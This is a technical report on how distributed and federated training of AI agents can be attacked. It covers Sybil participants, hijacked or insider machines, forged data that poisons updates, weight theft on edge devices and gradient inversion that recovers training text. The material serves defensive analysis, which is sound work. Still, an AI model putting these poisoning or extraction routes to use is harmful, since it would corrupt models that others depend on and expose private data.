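# Security risks of agentic AI systems that depend on distributed training across many devices

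## Agents and the ways to spread training over many machines

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. It consists of a model, usually a large language model, and ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls (such as a web search, a change to a file or a payment) and returns the results to the model as new input. A model that answers single questions in a chat window becomes an agent once somebody builds this loop around it. Distributed training means training one model on machines in several places, whoever owns them. The machines might be servers in two data centres of one company, ten thousand phones, or servers that strangers have lent over the internet.

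An agent's behavior comes largely from its training, and it often acts without a person approving every step. If the training runs on many machines, an attacker who controls one of them, or who tampers with something all of them use, may be able to change that behavior. How much the attacker can change depends on what the machines send one another and on who checks it.

### Weights, gradients and the stages of training

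A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into a prediction. A 12-billion-parameter model has 12 billion weights. In each training step, developers run the model on examples and measure its error as a single number, the loss. They then compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly in the opposite direction. A large training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

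Training begins with a long stage called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a trillion or more tokens of text. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program, a person or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

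A rollout is the record of one attempt. An agent's rollout covers a whole chain of actions, including its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists tool use among the abilities that reinforcement learning has improved, which is why this stage of training matters so much for agents.

### Copies of the whole model

In data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model and trains it on different data. After each step, the machines pool their gradients and apply the same update, so all the copies stay identical. This means sending roughly one number per weight at every step, which is manageable inside a data centre but far too slow over a home internet connection. For a 671-billion-parameter model and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that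 each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

The way out is to communicate less often. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, worked this out at Google for phones, and gave the method its name, federated learning. In each round a server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current weights. Each device trains on its own data for a while and returns the result, and the data itself never leaves the device. The server then combines the results by federated averaging:

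$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the update from device $k$ (its weights after local training minus the weights it received), $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that device, and $n$ is the total across all devices in the round. The new weights equal the old weights plus the average of the updates, with each update weighted by the number of training examples on its device.

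For example, three phones might train a model in which one weight is currently 1.00. Phone A has 500 examples and computes a change of +0.10, phone B has 300 and computes −0.20, and phone C has 200 and computes +0.40. The weighted mean of these changes is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.07, so the weight becomes 1.07. In a real model, the server repeats this calculation for every weight. The server never sees the examples, so it cannot count them. In the plain version of the method, it accepts each phone's reported example count $n_k$ and change $\Delta_k$ without verification.

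In federated averaging, every device begins each round from the server's weights. This shared start matters because averaging two neural networks that started from different weights may not produce a working one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each trained on 600 images. The average did better on the full training set than either original network when both had started from the same weights, but it was a bad model when they had started from different random weights. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than training in lockstep.

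*DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from phones to clusters of AI chips. Each cluster independently trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, typically for 500 "inner" steps, then calculates the difference between its starting and ending weights. The clusters average these differences, an "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, and every cluster starts again from the new version.

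DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one, because it gave better models. If the optimiser applied the average unchanged, DiLoCo would be federated averaging. Momentum also matters for security, because a participant's contribution in one round keeps affecting the model for some rounds afterwards.

With eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same compute and data but communicated 500 times as much. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Letting workers train alone for 1,000 steps between synchronisations, instead of 50, raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and the method becomes less efficient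 as more clusters join. Epoch AI equates going from one node to eight with cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates, "naively", that 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of a centralised run.

The 2023 version also made every cluster wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version from Google that removes the wait. Each cluster trains continuously, and a central synchroniser merges pieces of the model from whichever clusters have reported, as long as a minimum number have. It gives more weight to clusters that have processed more text, based on counts the clusters supply themselves. Few people inside one company have a motive to inflate these counts, but someone might if the clusters belonged to strangers.

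### One model cut into pieces

Data parallelism requires each participant to have enough memory for the entire model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this requirement by giving each participant only some of the model's layers, which process text in sequence to produce a prediction. The machine with the first layers turns the text into activations, which are lists of intermediate numbers, and sends them to the machine with the next layers. This continues until the last machine computes the loss. The machines then pass gradients of the loss with respect to the activations back in reverse order, and each machine uses them to work out how to change its own weights.

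In pipeline parallelism, machines send intermediate results in both directions for every batch of text, which made it much harder to run over slow connections. Weight gradients compress well because they contain a lot of redundancy. Activations contain less, and an error introduced at one layer grows as later layers process it.

In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues got round the problem by restricting certain weights to a small set of directions that all the machines know in advance. Each machine then sends only the coordinates along those directions, and the next one can rebuild the full activations without loss. The researchers, at the company Pluralis Research, report up to 99% compression. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers split over four regions and matched the progress of a run on data-centre connections. *Unextractable Protocol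 Models* (2026) calls decentralised pipeline training "now well established", but it cites only two methods and one public run in support.

Participants also depend on each other differently in a pipeline than in data parallelism. In data parallelism, each participant has a complete copy of the model, and one bad update gets mixed with the others. In a pipeline, each machine's output is the next machine's input, so every later machine depends on it. Large runs often combine the two, with several machines holding the same layers, so participants send both model updates and layer outputs.

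### Rollouts from remote machines

Reinforcement learning can also be divided among machines by stage. *TensorHub* (2026) divides a typical algorithm into rollout, scoring and training. The rollout stage takes most of the elapsed time, but it only runs the model, so it doesn't need the tight coordination that training does. A developer can therefore keep the training on one well-connected cluster and send the rollout work to cheap machines elsewhere. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a deployment of this type, with one central trainer and rollout machines across several cloud providers or regions.

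In the system of Song and colleagues, the trainer sends model weights to remote workers and receives text back. Each worker takes a prompt, generates a response, computes the reward, and returns all three with the version number of the model it used. The trainer keeps updating the model while workers are busy, so it discards any rollout whose model version lags by more than a set number of steps. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, training stayed stable with a permitted lag of up to six steps but collapsed at eleven.

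In the other direction, the trainer must send every worker updated weights. A single step changes only about 1% of them, so AuroraRL sends just the changes. Each worker still ends up with the full model, as *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out about two earlier systems. A developer who outsources rollouts this way has given a complete copy of the model to everyone who produces them.

The best-known open example is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the company Prime Intellect. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outsiders' machines generated the rollouts, separate validator machines checked them, and trusted central nodes updated the model. Relay servers controlled by the company then distributed the new weights. ECHO-2 describes the training as also running on a permissionless network of contributors, which contradicts the run's own report.

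This arrangement complicates the otherwise useful distinction between edge devices that only run a model and those that also train it. Edge devices are phones, vehicles, robots, sensors and local servers outside a data centre. Many of them only run a model that its maker trained elsewhere, and nothing they compute changes its weights, so an attacker who takes over one can misuse only that copy. When a device trains, its update enters a model that every other device will receive. Training is also much less common than running a model. McMahan and colleagues expected a phone to take part only while charged, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and for only a few rounds a day. A rollout worker only runs the model, but its output is training data, so for security purposes it belongs with the machines that train.

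### Who owns the machines

The same training algorithm can be safe or risky depending on who operates the computers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) want policymakers to use "distributed" only for runs that one central entity coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for runs where a community supplies the computers and there is no central coordination. The broader sense of "distributed" covers both, along with federated learning, so it helps to say who owns the computers whenever the term is used.

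One company may own all the sites. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In this arrangement, one security team sets the rules for every machine, and an attacker has to break in or already work at the company.

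Federated learning usually involves known parties, such as organisations that sign an agreement and keep their own data, or a fleet of devices running one maker's software. The operator knows which devices exist, at least in principle, but doesn't control what happens on them. Some internet-wide training runs are similar. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) notes that two earlier runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only participants on an approved list.

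A permissionless run has no such list. Covenant-72B let participants come and go freely and used a blockchain to coordinate them. The project expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so a gaming PC would not be enough. Participants trained alone for 30 steps at a time and then uploaded heavily compressed updates to cloud storage. A validator, a program that scores contributions, chose which updates to include in each round, and all participants downloaded and applied them.

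Even when anyone can join the training, parts of it remain centralised. Somebody operates the validator, and a single cloud company provided the storage. A 2025 survey by Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that had become fully decentralised.

### Faults, lies and what there is to protect

Security engineers sort harms by the property they damage. Integrity means that data, software and results are correct and that nobody has altered them without authority. A training run has integrity if the finished model is the one that honest work would have produced. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, which in distributed training applies to the participants' data and the model's weights.

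INTELLECT-2 protected integrity by having workers compare a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) of the weights they downloaded with one from the training nodes. Its relay servers protected availability by limiting how many requests each address could make. INTELLECT-2 did little to keep the weights confidential and had no reason to, since Prime Intellect planned to publish them. Federated learning instead prioritizes confidentiality by keeping the data on the device, although McMahan and colleagues already warned that an update can reveal some of that data.

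Machines also fail without an attacker. Crashes are the easy case because the other machines notice when one stops. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* handles crashes very well. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight decoupled clusters spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could continue without its failed parts and 27% for one that could not. However, the simulation included only chips that disappeared and later came back, not chips that stayed online and sent wrong numbers.

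In the harder case, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault, a machine may send anything, including messages that make it look healthy. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them tell different generals different things. The cause can be an attacker or just a damaged chip that miscalculates without reporting an error. A damaged chip errs at random, while an attacker can study the checks and choose an error that passes them, so a defence that works against damaged chips may fail against attackers.

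Without signed messages, the machines can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine, so tolerating one Byzantine machine requires at least four machines in total. This bound offers limited protection for training because agreement only means that all the honest machines end up with the same value. A participant can send the same false update to everyone without preventing agreement. There is also no single correct update to compare with, since two honest phones will propose different changes when their owners type different things.

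Members of each arrangement therefore have to rely on somebody. The table lists what they must take on trust with only the defences described above.

| Arrangement | What travels between machines | What members have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| One company, several sites | Updates to the weights | The company's own staff, hardware and network links, and the figures each site reports about its work |
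| Federated learning among known organisations or devices | Weights out to the devices, updates back | The server trusts devices to train on genuine data and count it honestly. Devices trust the server to send a sound model and not to pry into their updates |
| Permissionless data parallelism | Compressed updates that all participants can download | The validator, and the ability of its scoring to catch bad work from people nobody has vetted |
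| Pipeline parallelism, whoever the owners are | Activations forwards, their gradients backwards | Every machine earlier in the line for its inputs, and every machine later in the line for its gradients |
| Distributed rollouts with a central trainer | Prompts, responses and rewards in, new weights out | The trainer trusts workers to run the right model and report true results, and not to misuse their copy of the weights. Workers trust the source of the weights |

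## Whether the growth of agents increases reliance on distributed training

Weaknesses in distributed training matter more if the agents people use come to depend on it. The argument that they will rests on three claims. First, developers turn models into better agents through reinforcement learning, which requires many rollouts, and scattered machines with slow connections can produce them. Second, some of the most useful experience for training is held on devices, or inside organisations, that cannot share it. Third, the largest training runs need more power and chips than one site can supply.

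"Growth" can mean that people use more agents or that developers do more training, and either can happen without the other. One training run can serve any number of agents, so a company that goes from a thousand copies of an agent to a million needs many more machines to run the model but doesn't have to train anything again. A developer relies on distributed training, rather than just using it, if training a comparable agent in one place would be impossible or much more expensive.

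Agents can also improve after release without any change to their weights. If an agent's expense claim is rejected for lacking a second signature, the agent can write a note about the rule, which the surrounding software can store and add to later prompts. The developer can also rewrite the agent's instructions or give it a better tool. None of these changes involves sending training updates between machines. More agents therefore mean more training only where notes, instructions and tools can't fix the problem, such as when the model loses track partway through a long task.

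### Why reinforcement learning uses so many attempts

INTELLECT-2 gives a detailed public account of the resources that rollouts require. In each round of training, Jaghouar and colleagues collected 4,096 responses, 16 for each of 256 problems, and used them to update the model eight times. Their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each response with the others to the same problem. If three of the 16 are right, training makes those three more likely and the other 13 less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the comparison gives every response a score of zero and the model learns almost nothing from them.

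How often that happens depends on how hard the problem is. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of 16 carries no signal is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

The chance that a group gives no signal is almost zero at a success rate of $p = 0.5$, but 44% at $p = 0.05$ and 85% at $p = 0.01$. Filling a batch with 256 useful groups would take about 7,300 attempts at $p = 0.05$ and about 27,600 at $p = 0.01$. INTELLECT-2's trainer discarded the groups without signal, and workers kept producing attempts until the batch was full. Before training started, the team had also removed problems that were far too easy or too hard.

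This is why rollouts took most of the computing, averaging 4.5 times as much as training in the two main experiments. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this ratio to rise as developers move to harder tasks, where successes are rarer. Epoch AI adds that rollouts take up a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic operations, because a model generates text one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory.

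All this supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs many rollouts, but INTELLECT-2 is a reasoning model, and its training tasks did not involve the tools that agents use. Its 285,000 training tasks were 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming puzzles, each with an answer that a program could check. The team left web browsing and other tool calls to future work. The gains were also small. The finished model scored 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 76.6 for QwQ-32B, the model it started from, and did slightly worse at following instructions (81.5 against 83.4). Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already been through.

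### Sending rollout work to distant machines

Rollout workers don't have to communicate with one another, so a slow connection delays only the worker that has it. Each worker sends the trainer mostly text, perhaps tens of kilobytes for a long response. Workers receive far more data than they send, because each one needs the current weights. For INTELLECT-2, the weights came to 62 gigabytes, and sending them to all the workers took 14 minutes on average.

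The system hid this delay by training on responses from a model two rounds old. In the experiment with shorter responses, a full batch of checked rollouts was ready about 22 minutes after the weights had gone out, so delivery and collection together took about 36 minutes. The trainer needed only about 22 minutes to work through a batch, so its chips would have been idle more than half the time if it had waited for responses from the newest model. In a trial with a much smaller model, of 1.5 billion parameters, Jaghouar and colleagues saw no loss of performance from delays of up to four steps.

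Epoch AI counted more than 800 contributing machines. Still, "slow links" needs some qualification, because sending 62 gigabytes in 14 minutes takes about 590 megabits per second. A household that downloads at 100 megabits per second would need 83 minutes for each new set of weights, and the trainer would finish nearly four more rounds in that time. Sending only the weights that changed, as AuroraRL does, would shorten this a lot. Memory is also a problem. Jaghouar and colleagues say rollout workers can run on consumer graphics cards, but 62 gigabytes of weights won't fit on one such card, so a contributor would need several cards or a way to share the model with other machines.

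Training is harder to distribute for agents than for models that only write answers. A worker that only writes answers needs a copy of the model and a list of problems, but an agent's rollout also needs somewhere to act, such as a file system, a browser or a mock company database. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the model's code on their own machines inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from accessing anything outside it. The team considered this enough for simple puzzles but said tasks that need file access would require stronger isolation.

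A developer that separates rollouts from training can still keep both in data centres. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic produces rollouts on two generations of Trainium, Amazon's data-centre chip. Prime Intellect is stronger evidence, because it had already built and tested software for using strangers' machines, yet it trained INTELLECT-3, its next and larger reinforcement-learning run, in one place. Epoch AI thinks the success of INTELLECT-3 prepares the way for larger runs over the internet. That may be right, but the run also shows that a company with every reason to promote distributed rollouts could do without them.

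### Experience that cannot leave the device

The privacy argument instead rests on the scarcity of data. A hospital might use an agent to book scans and chase missing test results. Records of what the agent tried and what went wrong would be good training material, but they are full of patients' details, and the hospital may have no right to send them to the developer. Federated learning would let several hospitals train on such records and share only model updates.

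The public internet runs don't test this idea, because they all distributed the computing but used data that anybody could have collected in one place. INTELLECT-2 used published problems, while Covenant-72B and the Pluralis Research run described below trained mostly on web text. A hospital consortium, by contrast, couldn't move its data but might have enough computers.

Training agents on local devices would also be hard to do with GRPO, the method that works for mathematics. GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task, and an agent on somebody's phone can't send 16 versions of an email to see which gets the best reply. There is usually no program that can check whether an email was good, either. Organisations could get round this by having the agent practise in simulated copies of their systems, or by training it to imitate actions that staff approved. But a simulation that contains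 no private data could just as well run at the developer's site, which removes the reason for training locally.

Memory is a further constraint on phones and small robots. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the machine also stores a gradient and, with the usual optimisers, two running averages for each weight. Developers can reduce this by freezing the model and training only a small set of added weights. A local server in a hospital or factory also has much more memory than a phone, so federated training of agents looks more plausible among a few organisations with servers than across millions of phones. McMahan and colleagues designed federated learning with phones in mind, but they tested it on far smaller models, for which memory would be less of an obstacle.

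Even where the data can't move, the organisation may not need to change any weights. The hospital's agent can keep its notes on the hospital's own server, as in the expenses example. Federated training would help if the lessons had to reach other hospitals, or if they involved a skill too complicated to write down.

### Power, chips and runs that outgrow one site

For the largest companies, the pressure to distribute training comes from limits on electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines what it would take to train one model with 10 gigawatts of power, which is more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce, according to Epoch AI. No single place in its survey had nearly that much spare power, so its hypothetical plan puts a data centre beside each of 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800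 megawatts of unused capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect the data centres.

The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, pooling their gradients after each step. Epoch AI assumed a model of 72 trillion parameters and about 1.8 million steps in 100 days, which leaves just under five seconds per step. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network through fibre. With links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, pooling the gradients would take a total of about 220 milliseconds per step, so training would take at most 5% longer than on a single site.

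A link of 6 petabits per second carries as much data as 100 million home connections uploading at 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI estimates the network's cost at $410 million, far less than the cost of the data-centre buildings (about $90 billion) or the servers ($150 billion).

Epoch AI judges that companies would still rather build on one campus. Long links add points of failure, permits for fibre across several states are difficult to obtain, and some future training method might need faster communication than a spread-out cluster allows. Companies spread out because of constraints on the power grid. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and a network of sites for anything above 10 gigawatts.

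There are already signs of training being spread across sites, though most involve short distances or come from companies selling the equipment. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA describes training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The networking company DriveNets (2026) announced in July that it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart for a cloud provider, and said the constraint was power at a single site. Its link carries 111 terabits per second, about a fiftieth of what Epoch AI's hypothetical network would need. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google now intends to run a whole campus of data centres as one system.

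*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out AI servers, reported in September that the supply of graphics chips "has gone to zero". A developer facing this shortage may have to rent capacity from several providers in different places. The shortage could also hold back training on volunteers' machines, because owners have less reason to lend chips that they could rent out.

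The shortage of power that pushes companies to distribute training has little to do with agents specifically. Companies were running short of sites because they wanted bigger models of every kind. Agents add to the shortage insofar as their training takes more computing, but they also make it easier to deal with, because rollouts don't need such high-capacity links between sites. Epoch AI used a run consisting entirely of pre-training as a worst case, and expects that much of a real 10-gigawatt cluster would be used to produce synthetic data and rollouts.

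### What compression does for home connections

Training over ordinary internet connections is a separate engineering problem. Epoch AI's estimate that training a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years assumed a full exchange of gradients after each of about 235,000 steps. Nobody would train that way, and the estimate mostly shows how much developers have to reduce communication.

Distributed training methods reduce communication by exchanging updates less often and sending less each time. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. For each block of 4,096 weights, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for the full block at 32 bits per number. The participant kept what it hadn't sent and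 added most of it to its next update, so small changes in a consistent direction were eventually sent.

In Epoch AI's example, the compression would shorten each exchange from eight days to about 80 minutes, and having participants work alone for 30 steps at a time would reduce the number of exchanges to about 7,800. The total would fall from 5,000 years to a little over one. This is only a rough estimate of transfer time. It assumes that the method works as well on a model nine times the size of Covenant-72B, and it leaves out the time each participant would need to download everyone else's updates. A 671-billion-parameter model would also fill more than a terabyte of memory, which no home computer has.

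Pipeline parallelism deals with the memory problem, and Pluralis Research demonstrated it publicly in July 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B. Each machine held one of the model's seven stages. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same amount of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and the model performed almost as well as a centrally trained reference model. The company still ran the gatekeeper that admitted machines and assigned them to stages.

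The table compares these runs with the largest ones by the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training. The figures for Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B are based on a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and for Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from xAI, come from Epoch AI's two analyses.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the machines | Operations |
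|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone, mostly with consumer cards, plus a few company machines | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with about eight B200 data-centre chips | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | One company | About $5 \times 10^{26}$ |

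Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues call the largest run of its kind, used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Pluralis-8B used about a twenty-thousandth. In December 2025, Epoch AI had found the same thousandfold gap between the largest internet training runs and frontier models. Computing for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year at the time, so the gap with the newest models is probably wider.

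Covenant-72B compares well with older models. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 scored 65.6 after training on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on two tests of common-sense reasoning (80.6 against 84.3, and 75.9 against 80.4). Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in data and training recipe. They also fine-tuned the model offline for chat after the public run, so only pre-training was distributed. Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B received agent training on strangers' machines.

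The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that rate continued while frontier runs grew fivefold a year, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the rate will continue because the supply of machines is limited. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have trained a model of the GPT-4 generation in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum could pay for a frontier run. From these precedents, Epoch AI estimates that internet training could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it doesn't expect it to reach the frontier this decade.

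### Who comes to rely on it

The few companies that train the largest models are the most likely to rely on distributed training. Each larger run needs more power, which gives them a stronger reason to split it between sites, and the extra network cost is small. They will probably train their agents across several of their own buildings or regions, with rollouts wherever there are spare chips. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres. But they also use other companies' premises. After Nanos and colleagues shared some of their findings from investigating the security of AI cloud providers, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that such providers "have limited cybersecurity". When a developer rents from several of them, its training also involves many employees of other firms.

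Hospitals, banks and device makers have a motive for federated training of agents, since some of their data can't be moved. Whether they come to rely on it depends on whether what the agents learn has to be trained into the model's weights, and whether anyone finds a good way to score actions that happen only once. Both questions are still open, but storing what agents learn in a local memory would be enough for many of these organisations. If shared training spreads in this group, it will probably start with a handful of organisations that know one another, where a single compromised member would contribute a large share of the updates.

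Projects that recruit strangers already rely on distributed training, because they couldn't afford a comparable cluster. Their share of the world's training computing is tiny, and the growth of agents has done little to change that so far. Prime Intellect's choice of a central cluster for INTELLECT-3 suggests that even supporters of distributed training will use one when they can get it. More people could still be exposed than that share implies, because anyone can download Covenant-72B's weights for free and build an agent on them. Rollouts are the part of distributed training most likely to grow with agents, because they take most of the computing and need the least coordination. A developer can also send rollouts to strangers' machines while keeping the training itself in its own data centre, so those machines could shape an agent whose developer never joined an internet training run.

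## How an attacker becomes a participant, and what a participant can read

A participant is any machine that contributes model updates, layer computations or rollouts to a training run. A participant is compromised if an attacker owns it, has taken it over or has fed it false data. An attacker who controls the machine can choose what it sends and read everything it receives. An attacker who only feeds it false data can influence the training somewhat, but cannot see the weights or anyone else's data.

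### Joining under one name or many

The easiest way into a permissionless run is to sign up. For INTELLECT-2, contributors installed worker software that checked their graphics chip, memory, storage and connection, then registered the machine on a shared ledger. The orchestrator, a program that hands out tasks, found the new machine and sent it a signed invitation. These checks covered the hardware but not its owner's identity. Jaghouar and colleagues limited the risk by letting outsiders produce only rollouts. They could also blacklist a machine that misbehaved, but a ban does little to stop an attacker who can register the same machine under a new name.

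In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. This increases the attacker's influence in federated learning because, as *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains, the server weights participants by their number or by how many examples they declare. An identity is often just a pair of cryptographic keys, which a computer can generate almost instantly. The false participants can all send the same update, or vary it slightly so they look unrelated.

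Faking many participants is harder when each one has to do a lot of computing. INTELLECT-2 used each machine's address to decide which problems it received, so an attacker couldn't submit one set of answers under 50 names. But federated learning on phones requires very little computing, and the server can't see the data an update supposedly came from.

Operators can also make identities harder to obtain by requiring a stake, a deposit that participants lose for bad work, or by making each newcomer's computer solve a puzzle. They can also give newcomers little influence until they have a record of useful contributions. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) compared these methods in a network where 30% of the identities were Sybils and participants voted on whether to accept a new version of the model. Votes weighted by reputation gave the right decision 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for puzzles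 and 47.6% for stakes.

Each puzzle took only five seconds of processor time, so the 300 false identities in the test needed 25 minutes in total. A harder puzzle or a larger stake would deter more attackers, but also more honest volunteers. The researchers who ran the comparison also developed the reputation system. They tested it against Sybils with no record of good work, but an attacker could build one by contributing honestly for a few weeks.

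Checking real identities is more reliable. The health-records system keeps a registry of approved participants and discards updates from anyone else. This suits hospitals, which can vouch for one another, but a run that does this is no longer permissionless.

### Taking over a participant that already belongs

An attacker who can't join may be able to take over a machine that already has. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned, notes that researchers have found flaws in the drivers and software that come with graphics chips and AI accelerators. These flaws range from data leaks to ways of running malware. The report also warns about environments where every machine runs the same software. In a fleet of identical robots, a flaw that gives access to one may give access to thousands. The attacker would then control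 as many participants as in a large Sybil attack, and each would pass an identity check. Malicious software packages, which a later section covers, can have the same effect.

An attacker may be able to join the training by stealing a participant's credentials. Machines usually identify themselves by signing messages with a secret key, and anyone who copies the key can send updates from another computer. Keeping the key in a chip that signs messages but never releases the key makes this harder, because a thief then needs the device. Malware running on the device can still use the chip to sign messages.

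Insiders already have legitimate access, so identity checks and stakes do little against them. A company can keep logs that no single administrator can delete and require two people to approve changes to the training code. These measures work less well in a federation, where each member manages its own staff.

False data is the hardest route to close, because the device runs genuine software, its keys are safe and it computes its update correctly. *Agentic Edge AI*, by Huq and Reyes, describes devices such as Ballie, Samsung's rolling home robot, which has cameras, microphones and a laser sensor. It lists federated learning as a popular way for such devices to improve. If a robot trained on what its cameras recorded, a visitor could influence its next update by putting misleading objects in front of them. A hospital agent that learned from incoming referrals would have the same problem with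 forged ones.

### Why edge devices are harder to protect

An edge device may be in a shop, a car or the attacker's own home rather than in a data centre with guards and locked doors. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* says that attackers may have physical access to the device, and that the model, the customer's data, the credentials and the controls of physical equipment may all be in the same place.

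Microsoft distinguishes theft at rest, when someone copies stored files or keys, from theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds them decrypted in memory. Encrypting the disk helps only with theft at rest. Some processors protect memory from the machine's operator, but unless that protection extends to the graphics chip, someone who controls the host may still be able to read the weights there. Remote attestation, which a later section explains, lets the model's owner check what a device is running before releasing the keys.

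A disconnected device also can't receive revocations, the messages that cancel a stolen key or withdraw permission to use a model. Microsoft addresses this by treating access as a lease that expires unless the device provides fresh evidence that it is in an approved state. The device can't send an update while it is offline, and the training server can check its status when it reconnects, so the danger is mostly to what the device already holds. Before it reconnects, an attacker can copy the weights or use credentials that local equipment still accepts.

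The table sets out the main routes for each kind of owner.

| Who owns the machines | Main routes in | What raises the attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Insiders, stolen staff credentials, break-ins at the company or its cloud provider | Hardware keys, approval by two people, one security policy for all sites |
| Known organisations | The least secure member's staff and systems, false records from outside | Identity checks, hardware keys, minimum security rules for members |
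| A fleet of consumer devices | Buying a device, physical capture, malware, false sensor data | A key in each device's hardware, so that every identity requires a real device |
| Anyone who joins | Signing up once or many times | Stakes, reputation, work that is expensive to fake |

NCC Group recommends distributed training only where one entity owns all the machines or where privacy and integrity aren't critical. This is sensible for a company with a choice, but it rules out federated learning for the hospitals and banks that have the best reason to use it.

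### Reconstructing text from an update

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the update they produced, which is called gradient inversion. In the original method, published by Zhu, Liu and Han in 2019, the attacker starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the real one. According to *SoK*, a 2024 survey by Du, Hu and colleagues, most later work has been on images. Text is harder because an attacker can't adjust words in small steps the way they can adjust the brightness of a pixel.

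Newer attacks on language models exploit the structure of the gradient. Many layers multiply their input $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output $Q$. For such a layer, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

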